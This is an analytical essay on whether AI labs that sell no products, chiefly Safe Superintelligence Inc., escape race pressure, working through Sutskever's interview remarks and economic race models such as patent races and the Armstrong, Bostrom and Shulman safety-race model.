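# Race pressure on AI labs that sell no products

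## Labs that sell nothing, and the claim that this protects safety

Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems also sell them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge customers to use their models, release new versions every few months, and stand to lose business when a competitor's model is better or cheaper. Many people who worry about advanced AI think this competition makes it more dangerous, because a developer that spends longer on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. One of them is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* reports his argument that competition between developers could make it harder to prioritise safety.

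Some younger labs sell nothing and fund their research with investors' money. The founders of the best known of them, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), say that this arrangement shields their safety work from commercial pressure. The claim seems plausible, but a lab without customers may still have reasons to hurry. It may want the benefits of being first or be reacting to what other labs achieve, and it still has to attract researchers and computing power. How much a lab gains by having no customers depends on how much of the pressure would have come from them.

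A *lab without products* is an AI developer that currently sells no models, services or access, even if it plans to later. *Product competition* is rivalry for customers and revenue through releases, features and prices. *Race pressure*, a broader term, is the incentive for a lab to move faster than it would if no rival could finish first. It tempts a lab to cut its *safety margin*, which is the time, staff, computing power and testing it devotes to lowering risk beyond what it would if speed were its only goal. The *prize* is whatever the first or leading lab gains at the end of the race, which could be profit, power, scientific credit or control over how the technology is used. *Interim income* is money from customers during the race.

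Suppose, as a made-up example, that a lab with no possible rival would test a new system for twelve months before using it, and that the same lab with both rivals and customers would test it for two. Race pressure then shortens testing by ten months. If the lab gave up its customers but still had rivals, and went back to testing for eleven months, nearly all of the pressure came through customers, and SSI's founders have found a real remedy. If it tested for three months, giving up products did little to reduce the pressure. The figure could also fall below two, if customers had been slowing the lab down. Outsiders don't have these numbers for any real lab, so most of the evidence is indirect.

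### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

Ilya Sutskever's experience at OpenAI probably explains much of the design of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher, was OpenAI's chief scientist when it released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI then shifted from research to products and revenue, which reportedly left Sutskever and his team with fewer resources for studying the risks of advanced AI. He fell out with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and came close to ousting him. Sutskever left in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross has since gone to Meta.

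SSI raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and investors valued it at $5 billion that September. It raised about $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation that JNS gives as $30 billion and Sutskever as $32 billion. In July 2026, the chip maker Nvidia bought a stake. Their announcement, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026), doesn't give the amount. According to Singh, The Economist puts Nvidia's investment at $5 billion and the total SSI has raised at $8 billion. *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, gives about the same figure for Nvidia but a total of $7 billion. The higher total looks more likely, since Sutskever said in late 2025, before Nvidia invested, that SSI had raised $3 billion.

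The company is tiny for that much money. It had about 20 employees at the time of the 2025 funding round and just over 50 in August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had each long passed a thousand. It is also very secretive. JNS reports that SSI discourages employees from naming it on their LinkedIn profiles and that job candidates have to put their phones in a signal-blocking case before they enter the office. SSI published no research in its first two years, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). This secrecy makes SSI a difficult test case, because outsiders cannot see how large its safety margin is and have to start from the founders' own words when judging their claim.

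### What the founders claim

In a founding statement of a little over two hundred words on Safe Superintelligence's website, the founders describe a "straight-shot" lab. They plan to go directly to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work) without selling weaker systems along the way. They write that having a single goal spares them the distraction of management overhead and product cycles, and that their business model leaves safety, security and progress all "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

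In the same statement, the founders promise to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" on the condition that safety always stays ahead. People who cite SSI as an example of an unhurried lab tend to leave this sentence out. It doesn't contradict the claim of insulation. Read strictly, it makes speed the aim and safety a condition on that aim. But the founders don't say how to measure whether safety is ahead, or how far ahead it must be. It is also not obvious why a lab with no customers waiting should go as fast as possible.

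The sentence may have innocent explanations that don't involve a race. The founders say that they treat safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems with engineering solutions. Someone who sees the two as one body of work might think that faster progress on one means faster progress on the other, and would have no reason to apologise for wanting both. The statement is also a recruiting notice, and the sentence may be there partly because ambitious engineers like to hear that a company moves fast. Still, it is hard to reconcile the sentence with the idea that a lab without products has stopped caring about pace.

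The founders claim to be free of "short-term" commercial pressure, the kind that comes with this quarter's sales and the next release. They make no such claim about the long run, and could hardly do so, because they took money from investors who expect a return. Hetzner (2024), covering the launch for Fortune, noted that the founders had not made clear how they would pay their bills and reward those investors while building a safe superintelligence.

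In November 2025, seventeen months after SSI was founded, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever how the company would make money. Sutskever replied that it was concentrating on research for now and that the answer would "reveal itself". In the same interview he gave his fullest account so far of why SSI stays out of the market and why it might later enter it.

He argues for staying out of the market because companies in it have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them. A lab outside can concentrate on research and enter the market only when it is ready. He did not say which trade-offs he meant. Presumably a company with customers must sometimes choose between releasing a model when its researchers are satisfied and releasing it when a competitor does, and must move people from long-term work to what customers ask for. That would fit what reportedly happened to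 his own team at OpenAI.

But when Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said SSI might have to change course for pragmatic reasons if superintelligence turns out to be far off. He didn't name those reasons, but money is the obvious one. He forecast that an AI that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. Even a company with $8 billion might struggle to last 20 years without selling something.

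He also sees value in releasing powerful AI so that people can see it. He finds an essay about what AI will do interesting, but thinks seeing an AI do it is incomparably more persuasive. He told Patel that over the previous year he had come to put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, and that this might change SSI's plans. Even on a straight shot, he would expect to release the final system gradually.

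Sutskever has a stake in the company, so his praise of insulation is weak evidence that it works. His doubts carry somewhat more weight because they cut against the company's main selling point, but they concern whether staying out of the market is affordable and whether it is good for the public. Patel suggested to him more than once that SSI meant to be at the frontier when superhuman AI arrives, and Sutskever never objected. He called SSI an attempt to be "a voice and a participant". He never claimed in the interview that having no customers makes a lab indifferent to when it reaches the frontier.

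### Which labs still sell nothing

SSI may soon stop being a lab that sells no products. In early August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides holds a stake in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release its first model that month. 机器之心 traces the August date to this remark. On 26 August Globes also cited Baker as the source of news that a release would come by early the following week.

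Many rumours followed the forecast. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, said he had been given access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. A researcher at the University of Toronto described trying an impressive model from an anonymous company. Andrew Curran, who comments on AI news, passed on talk of a breakthrough at a lab outside the top tier and said it was unverified. None of the three named SSI, but readers assumed they meant it. Some of the reports also explained how the model works, with a confidence that no public evidence supports.

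August passed with no apparent report of a release. Singh, writing on 22 October 2026, still presents SSI as a leading example of a research lab with long-term aims and mentions no model from it. SSI therefore appears to remain a lab without products, though some outsiders may be trying a model in private. Even a public release would not by itself show that SSI sells a product, since a company can release a model without charging for it.

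Globes also reports that some of SSI's investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards launching a product. If true, this would matter more than the release date, because pressure from investors is commercial pressure, and a lab can be under it without having any customers. But Globes presents the claim as an estimate and names no source, so it is weak evidence.

SSI is one of many young research labs that investors and journalists now call "neolabs". According to Singh, The Economist found 29 of them founded over a two-year period, with $23 billion raised between them. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, so at least 19 had nothing on sale at the time of the count.

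Ineffable Intelligence is probably another large lab that sells nothing. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it is valued at $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Whether it has any paying customers is uncertain, as it is for two other young labs, AMI Labs and Recursive Superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, no longer belongs on the list. It raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion and now sells access to models through Tinker, a platform on which researchers and developers adapt AI models to their own purposes. The definition above says "for the time being" because a lab that sells nothing may start selling later.

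### Two meanings of "no products"

Much of the disagreement about labs like SSI comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "no products." It can mean that a lab earns nothing while the work is going on. It can also suggest that the lab would not much mind if somebody else got to superintelligence first. A university group that studies AI out of curiosity might come close to fitting both descriptions.

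SSI meets only the description about income, because it has no revenue but still has a prize to race for. Its founders write of "one goal and one product", and that product is superintelligence. The company repeated the phrase in its July 2026 announcement with Nvidia. Investors valued SSI at $32 billion because they expect superintelligence to pay off later, and all of the company's financial value depends on that.

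The interest doesn't have to be financial, either. Sutskever told Patel that he could see things going well, at least for quite some time, if the first several extremely powerful systems care for sentient life. Someone who believes this, and who also believes their own lab is more likely than others to build one that cares, has a strong reason to want their lab's system to be among the first several, even if it would make no money.

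How much this hurries a lab depends on how the gains are divided. In a *winner-take-all* race, nearly all of them go to whoever arrives first. Patel suggested to Sutskever that this might happen if one company were first to build a system that can learn every job in the economy. Sutskever granted that the argument was valid but said he had a strong intuition against it. He expects several such systems to appear at roughly the same time, and he expects companies to specialise as they do in other markets, with one ahead in litigation and another in a different field. If he is right, a lab loses less by coming third and can spend a few extra months on testing at less risk to its position. As support, he cited the history of AI companies copying each other's advances. That history is reasonable evidence about ordinary products, but less clearly evidence about superintelligence.

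There are two positions to test. The first is that having no customers protects a lab's safety work. On this view, customers create immediate pressure, because if a competitor releases a better model in March, sales fall in April. The prize is distant, and nobody knows when it will come or whether it exists in the form people imagine, so a lab pursuing only the prize can spend half a year on safety without feeling much of a loss. Sutskever's experience at OpenAI gives this some support, but it is one episode, known to the public mainly through press accounts of a bitter dispute.

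The opposing view is that a lab without customers still faces race pressure, because it watches its rivals and its founders and investors still want to reach superintelligence. On this view, giving up products might even increase the pressure. If another company reaches superintelligence first, OpenAI may at least have a business to fall back on for a while, while SSI would have only its research and investors who had funded it to build superintelligence.

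## Why a prize for arriving first needs no customers

Since the late 1970s, economists have built models of patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention. The first to finish gets the patent and the profits that follow, and the others get nothing. In the simplest models, no firm has anything to sell until the race is over.

SSI is in a similar position, with two differences. A careless winner of a patent race doesn't endanger everyone else, and patent law makes the race winner-take-all, whereas nobody knows whether a race to superintelligence would be. The patent models are still a good place to start because they show how a rival alone can make speed valuable.

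### How a rival makes speed worth more

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays for its research once, at the start. A larger payment buys a higher chance of success per month, and that chance stays the same until somebody succeeds. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis that reviews the early models, gives a formula for what a firm can expect to gain. In slightly simplified notation it is

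xV / (r + x + a) − c(x)

Here V is the prize, x is the firm's own chance of success per month, a is the sum of its rivals' chances, r is the monthly rate at which the firm discounts later money, and c(x) is the cost of its research.

In a made-up case, the prize is $100 million, the discount rate is 0.5 per cent a month, and a firm is considering raising its chance of success from 2 to 3 per cent a month. If it has no rivals, this raises its expected prize from $80 million to $85.7 million, and the extra $5.7 million comes entirely from getting the money sooner. If it has one rival with a 2 per cent monthly chance, the same increase in speed raises its expected prize from $44.4 million to $54.5 million. The gain is now $10.1 million, because going faster also makes the firm more likely to beat its rival. The rival therefore nearly doubles what the firm would pay to go faster.

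More rivals don't always make a firm hurry more. With ten rivals of the same kind, the increase is worth only $3.9 million, since the firm will probably lose either way. Consistent with this, Loury finds that each firm spends less on research as the number of competitors grows. The invention still arrives earlier because more firms are looking for it.

Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1980) got the opposite result for each firm by changing how firms pay for research. Its firms pay as they go and stop when anyone succeeds, and each works faster when rivals join. Vickers's algebra shows why. A firm keeps adding speed until the cost of a little more equals the prize minus the value of still being in the race. Suppose the prize is 100 and being in the race is worth 60, so finishing now gains the firm 40. If new rivals cut the value of being in the race to 25, finishing now gains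 it 75, and it will pay more to finish.

Labs that pay salaries and rent computing power by the month look more like the firms in Lee and Wilde's model, and labs that buy a data centre in advance look more like those in Loury's. Most labs probably do some of both. Vickers put both kinds of spending into one model and found that extra rivals could raise or lower each firm's effort, so theory doesn't settle whether a fifth lab makes the other four hurry. Theory is clearer about the difference between having no rival and having one, which is the comparison that defines race pressure. A rival of similar speed usually makes a patient firm go faster, whether the firm pays in advance or as it goes.

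The prize in these models, V, stands for profits, which eventually come from customers. But the formula would be the same for any other kind of prize, as long as only the winner gets it at the end.

A lab like SSI hopes to separate competition for customers from competition in research. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) treat the two separately in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*. In their analysis, competition in the current product market lowers the level of innovation compared with monopoly, while competition in research raises it, possibly beyond what is best for society. A lab without products has left the product market but still competes in research. The firms in their analysis aren't building anything dangerous, so the result isn't evidence about safety, but it does count against the assumption that rivalry over customers must be what makes research too fast.

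How much rivals matter also depends on how close they are. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race with no luck involved, in which two players take turns responding to each other. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* gives a related reason why competition in a race can end early, which is that a follower drops out if the leader can be sure of keeping its lead. To stay in, the follower needs some hope of becoming the favourite, not just a decent chance of winning.

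The rivalry returns when progress depends partly on chance. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that in such a race the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985), Grossman and Shapiro found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

AI research involves plenty of luck, and a new idea could presumably move a small lab from behind into the lead. SSI seems to be counting on this. Sutskever told Patel that the company differs from others mainly in its technical approach. In these models, a lab that is far behind but has a real chance of leaping ahead would feel some pressure, and a lab level with the leader would feel much more. Outsiders don't know which position SSI is in.

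### Adding a disaster to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a dangerous race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is roughly how fast it could go if it took no precautions. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

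The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it goes well, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

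Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. Call the gap between the leader and the runner-up Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up has to give up the same amount of safety as the leader and then a further Δ to make up for being less capable. It would win with a safety level just under s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to overtake when

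s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without losing the race. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so it runs a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level of about 0.4. Winning would be worth 0.4 to the runner-up and letting the leader win only 0.3, so the runner-up would overtake. When the leader chooses 0.4, the two options are worth the same to the runner-up, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With the same gap and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

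The inequality contains only the runner-up's payoffs. This doesn't affect Armstrong and colleagues' results, because they give every team the same enmity. But if teams differed, the leader's safety would depend on how much the runner-up minded losing. This matters for SSI's claim. Suppose a lab gave up its products and really did stop caring who finished first. If it was in the lead, it would still have to cut its safety level to stay ahead of a runner-up that did care. If it was the runner-up, its indifference would let the leader be fully safe.

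The results change when teams know less. In one version, each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. In another, no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the second version was close to the truth, since organisations knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI was to build. The table gives the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, when capabilities are spread evenly over a range as wide as the difference between full precautions and none.

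| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team without this information has to choose one safety level for all situations. In equilibrium, it chooses the width of the capability range divided by the product of e and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. With more information, some teams learn that cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind.

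At enmity 0.5, the table shows more risk when teams know only their own capability than when capabilities are public knowledge. At enmity 1 the two cases are equally risky, but public knowledge becomes more dangerous if the capability range is wider. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table. It can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and the range is wide enough, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

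A company that sells its models shows its rivals roughly how good they are. SSI doesn't, so its lack of products might also affect the race through secrecy, apart from any effect of lost income. The real situation matches none of the race model's three cases, because SSI can see what its rivals release while they can only guess at what SSI has, and the model has no version in which one team knows more than the others. Secrecy could make rivals calmer if they assume SSI is far behind, or more nervous if rumours of a breakthrough convince them that it isn't.

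The model has no term for sales. Teams have no customers to lose by taking longer and no income during the race. Their only payoff is 1, 1 − e or 0 at the end, and the risk of disaster can still exceed 80 per cent. If the assumptions are roughly right, race pressure can be severe without product competition. Estimating how much worse sales would make it requires a model with a separate term for them.

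SSI's founders say they work on safety and capabilities in tandem, so they might reject the assumption that every bit of safety slows a team down. The closest the model comes to their view is a very wide capability range, where skill decides the race and a team gains little by skipping precautions. The risk then falls. With five teams that know nothing and have enmity 1, it reaches zero once the range is five times as wide as in the table. But this is a claim about the technology, and it would be just as true for a lab with customers.

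### When a safety mission supplies the motive

Enmity can come from concern about safety as well as from hatred or greed. A founder might want no money or credit and be happy for another lab to build superintelligence, provided it went well, but think that rivals are less careful than they believe and that their precautions work only 60 per cent as well as they should. If a rival wins with a safety level of s, this founder expects success with probability 0.6s. In the model, someone with an enmity of 0.4 and no doubts about the rival would value the rival's win at the same amount, so the two would make the same choices.

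Suppose the founder's lab is the runner-up, with a gap of 0.2, and that the leader would take every precaution if nobody had any enmity or suspicion. The founder, however, believes the leader has a 60 per cent chance of success. By skipping some precautions, the founder's lab could overtake the leader and have a nearly 80 per cent chance of success. This makes the world safer if the founder is right about the leader, but otherwise it turns a safe outcome into a 20 per cent risk of disaster.

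But the leader can keep its lead by reducing its safety level to 0.5 (0.2 divided by 0.4). The leader then still wins, the founder gains nothing, and the chance of success is 50 per cent if the suspicion was wrong. If the suspicion was right, the chance is only 30 per cent, half of what it would have been had the founder stayed out. So a well-founded belief in one's own greater care isn't enough to justify racing, because the rival may notice and speed up.

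*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while all three were at OpenAI, treats AI companies as if they cared only about profit, and describes this as a kind of worst case. It argues that other motives, such as wanting to help people, will generally favour responsible development and "rarely push against it". That seems right when a company's choice of how careful to be has no effect on who wins, but wrong when the motive is a belief about who *ought* to win. A company that wanted only money could accept a share of the profits and drop out, but a founder who thinks the rival's system may kill everyone has no reason to take that deal.

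Several labs could each sincerely hold this belief about the others. They can't all be the most careful, but the model requires only that they believe it. Each would then act with some enmity, even if none had or wanted customers.

It is unclear how far this describes SSI. In his interview with Patel, Sutskever sounded fairly hopeful about other companies. He predicted that they would become much more "paranoid" about safety once AI starts to feel powerful, and said that fierce competitors were already beginning to work together on it. He also expects them all to come to want their first superintelligence to care about people or about sentient life in general. A founder who believes this should have relatively little enmity toward rivals.

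His actions fit less well. Sutskever told Patel that Meta offered to buy SSI and that he refused. He may have expected SSI to be worth more later, or wanted to keep doing research his own way. But his refusal is also consistent with caring who builds the system. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less danger. Founding SSI added a team to the race, and refusing Meta's offer kept it there. SSI's founders could reply that adding a careful team is different from adding an average one. The model can't test that claim, because its teams differ only in capability.

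### Whether being first pays

So far we have assumed that the prize goes to the winner. If coming second were nearly as good, enmity would be close to zero and labs would have much less reason to hurry.

The argument that a small lead could become decisive assumes that AI will speed up AI research. A lab a few months ahead could use its system to build a better one, repeat the process, and be far ahead before anyone caught up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses this as a danger in the rivalry between the United States and China. It notes that some writers think the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and that these writers count groups other than states, which could include companies, among the possible winners.

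Rendall and colleagues also report doubts from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could stop even a superintelligence from disarming a nuclear power, and from others who think espionage would soon wipe out any lead. Espionage probably threatens a company's lead even more than a state's, since a company has fewer ways to protect its secrets. SSI's secrecy suggests that it takes this risk seriously.

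The evidence for a first-mover advantage is mixed in more ordinary markets. Askell and colleagues list several advantages of going first. Some depend on having customers, such as making it hard for users to switch to a competitor, but a company can also get scarce hardware, data and researchers before anyone else without having any customers. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research without paying for it and know more about what regulators will require, and some studies suggest that arriving late is often better. Askell and colleagues therefore assume a moderate first-mover advantage in their analysis rather than predict one.

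They also point out that the race may have no finish line. Companies might just keep trying to stay ahead of each other, as they do in many industries. This would be awkward for a lab like SSI, which would have to keep up with no single moment when it wins the prize.

Sutskever's forecast that several superintelligent systems will arrive at about the same time also counts against a decisive lead. He also told Patel that a system running on a continent-sized cluster of computers could be extremely powerful, which suggests that size might matter more than a few months' head start. His forecast is hard to weigh because he has more relevant experience than almost anyone, but was talking about systems that, by his own account, nobody yet knows how to build.

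Even if he is right, the race might not be much safer, because labs that are nearly level can still cut a lot of corners when second place is almost as good as first. In the full-information version of the Armstrong model, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity. If several labs arrive together, coming second may be less bad, which lowers enmity, but the gap is also smaller. If enmity falls from 1 to 0.5 while the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader's safety level drops from 0.2 to 0.1. If enmity were only 0.1, a gap of 0.2 would allow full safety, but a gap of 0.02 would put the safety level back at 0.2.

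It therefore matters why the labs arrive together. They might be close because each is working as fast as it can and could still pull ahead, which is the dangerous case, or because no lab can pull ahead, for example when every advance leaks or is copied immediately. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an idealized version of the second case, in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. The contest for first place then disappears, which is part of why labs in the model slow down. Real copying takes time, so real labs are probably somewhere in between. In his remark, Sutskever doesn't make clear which kind of closeness he expects.

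Labs could also choose to make second place better. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. This narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it works like lowering enmity. If companies with enmity 1 each pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, their effective enmity falls to 0.5, and with a gap of 0.2 the leader's safety level doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If they value the causes less, and rate a donation as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, the safety level rises only to 0.32.

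A lab without products could sign such a pledge as easily as any other, and in the model the pledge would change the prize itself, which giving up customers doesn't do. But it wouldn't help much with the founder who distrusts everyone else's precautions. Bova and colleagues assume a prize that companies can divide, like money or market share. The founder in the earlier example has an enmity of 0.4 that comes entirely from the fear that a rival's system will fail, so it would stay at 0.4 even if the winner promised to give away every dollar.

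## Taking sales income out of two race models

A race between labs can be dangerous even without sales. To see how much sales add, one can take a model in which labs also earn money along the way and set those earnings to zero. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) built such a race game in *To regulate or not*. They did not set the earnings to zero, so the calculations for that case below apply their formulas rather than report their results.

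### Customers in every round

Two labs race through W rounds of development. In each round a lab either takes safety precautions, at a cost of c, or skips them, which costs nothing and makes it s times as fast. The labs also sell what they have built so far. These sales bring in interim income of b per round, which the labs split in proportion to their speeds, so a lab that is 1.5 times as fast as its rival gets 60 per cent. The first lab to finish all W rounds wins the prize, B, and the labs share it if they finish together.

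An unsafe lab runs two risks. In each round, with probability f, people find out that it is unsafe and don't use its product, so it earns nothing from the market that round. A lab that never takes precautions also has a probability d of causing a disaster and losing everything it has gained, including the prize. In the basic version the disaster hurts only the careless lab, whereas in the Armstrong model it is equally bad for everyone.

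The table gives a lab's payoff in one round, before the prize and the risk of disaster come in.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is safe | b/2 − c | fb + (1 − f)b/(s + 1) − c |
| Lab is unsafe | (1 − f)sb/(s + 1) | (1 − f²)b/2 |

A safe lab with an unsafe rival gets the whole market if the rival is caught, and the smaller share if it isn't. When both labs are unsafe, each gets half the market if neither is caught and all of it if only the other is. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, gives (1 − f)b/2 for two unsafe labs, but its own explanation leads to the formula above.

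Han and colleagues calculate the payoff for the whole race by adding the prize and averaging over the rounds. Two safe labs finish together after W rounds, so each gets B/(2W) per round on top of its sales. An unsafe lab racing a safe one wins the whole prize in W/s rounds, which comes to sB/W per round. They multiply the unsafe lab's total by 1 − d, its chance of avoiding disaster.

### What changes when the market disappears

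Suppose both labs are taking precautions and one of them considers stopping. Per round, it would gain

(1 − d)[sB/W + (1 − f)sb/(s + 1)] − [B/2W + b/2 − c]

Let the unsafe lab be 1.5 times as fast, with a 30 per cent chance of disaster and a 20 per cent chance of being found out. The prize part of the formula is then 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.5, or 0.55, times B/W. The market part is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.5, or −0.164, times b. The lab also saves the cost of precautions, so its total gain is

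0.55B/W − 0.164b + c

Here the prize gives labs a reason to hurry, but income from customers favors safety. A lab that hurries gets a larger share of the market, but it may lose that share if people find out or a disaster happens, and on balance it earns less from sales than if it had kept its half. Removing sales income by setting b to zero therefore makes skipping precautions *more* attractive.

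Removing the market raises a lab's gain from abandoning safety by a larger proportion in longer races. Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and B = 10,000. With these values, a lab in a race of 100 rounds gains 55.3 per round by abandoning safety if there is a market and 56 if there isn't, so the market makes little difference. In a race of a million rounds, the prize is worth almost nothing per round, and the gain nearly triples, from 0.35 with a market to 1.01 without. The lab still gains with a market because the market penalty of 0.66 is smaller than the cost of precautions.

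Customers can also have the opposite effect. The next table gives the market part of the formula, as a fraction of b, for a lab that is 1.5 times as fast when unsafe. A positive number means customers reward haste.

| Chance of disaster | Never found out | Found out 10% of the time | Found out 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.10 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| 10% | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| 30% | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.16 |

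In general, customers favour safety when (1 − d)(1 − f) is less than (s + 1)/2s, which is 0.83 at this speed. With a 30 per cent chance of disaster, they favour it even if nobody ever finds out about unsafe work, because the disaster risk alone threatens enough of the lab's sales. With no chance of disaster, people would have to find out more than a sixth of the time. In the worked case, the unsafe lab would have to be more than 8.3 times as fast as the safe one to reverse the result.

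So SSI's founders could be right about customers if the AI market matches the top left-hand corner of the table, where customers see little besides speed and a lab doesn't expect to lose its business through carelessness. That description isn't far-fetched. But even there, giving up customers would remove only the market's reward for haste, and the prize would still reward it unless the chance of disaster was above two-thirds.

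Han and colleagues probably overstate the prize term by averaging over rounds. Winning in two-thirds of the time raises a lab's prize per round by half, which makes sense if the lab can start another race straight away. If there is only one race, comparing totals seems better. The unsafe lab then expects 0.7 of the prize, instead of the 0.5 it would expect by being safe, and being unsafe no longer raises its expected prize once the chance of disaster passes 50 per cent. In the worked case, this changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

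### Long races and a distant prize

Han and colleagues mainly study what happens when many labs play this game and copy whichever ones do best. In short races, safety spreads only if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent when s is 1.5. The labs would all earn more by being safe whenever it is above 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent. Between those two figures they all end up unsafe and are worse off for it. With five labs instead of two, the chance of disaster has to exceed 94 per cent before safety spreads, because at least one lab is more likely to cut corners and win.

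When Han and colleagues set the chance of disaster at 60 per cent, unsafe labs take over in short races and safe labs win out in long ones. In a long race, the prize adds little per round, and most of what a lab could lose in a disaster is its regular income from sales.

This good result depends on labs having customers. With a 60 per cent chance of disaster and a 20 per cent chance of being found out, the formulas imply that labs will tend to drift towards safety if the race lasts more than about 7,400 rounds. With b set to zero, they drift towards unsafe work however long the race is, partly because a lab without sales has no income to cover the cost of precautions. But even if precautions were free, safety would spread only if the chance of disaster exceeded 78 per cent, whatever the length of the race.

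This result counts against the idea that a distant prize puts little pressure on a lab. In this game, a lab that has only the prize to play for compares winning all of it with sharing it, and the comparison comes out the same whether the prize is near or far. A longer wait reduces the gain from haste, but also the value of everything else the lab has in the game. Real researchers also care about things such as interesting work, their salaries and their reputations, which could easily matter more to them than a distant prize. The game leaves these out, so it probably makes a lab without customers look more single-minded than it would be.

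It also matters that SSI left the market while its rivals kept selling. If one lab stops selling, its rival may get the whole market and so have more to lose. In the worked case, the remaining seller's gain from abandoning safety would be 0.55B/W − 0.44b + c. In the million-round race this is about −0.75, so the seller would keep its precautions, whereas with two sellers each would have gained 0.35 by dropping them. The lab without customers would gain 1.01 by dropping its own. At least in a long race, then, a lab that leaves the market becomes less careful but makes its rival more careful. In a short race, the prize outweighs both effects.

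These results rest on strong assumptions. A lab caught working unsafely loses only its customers and can still win the prize, so getting caught has no consequences for a lab with no market. That would change if a government could stop the lab or its researchers would leave. Han and colleagues also tried a version where a lab that gets caught loses the market for many later rounds too. The results for short races stayed the same, and those for long races were as if unsafe work was always discovered. The game also assumes that customers punish unsafe developers in this way, which real customers may not do.

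Their judgements about what is best for society also need some care, because they count only the racing labs' payoffs. For long races with a low chance of disaster, they conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking. They rate the same behaviour as best for the group even in a version where disasters also harm rival labs. No version counts harm to people outside the race, which is most of what is at stake with a technology that might kill bystanders.

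### A race with no revenue in the payoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, leaves customer revenue out from the start and calculates how much race pressure remains. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do all the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, safety and making models more capable. The fraction that goes to making models more capable is the *research share*. In the main version, safety always gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest, but the money customers pay doesn't count towards a lab's payoff.

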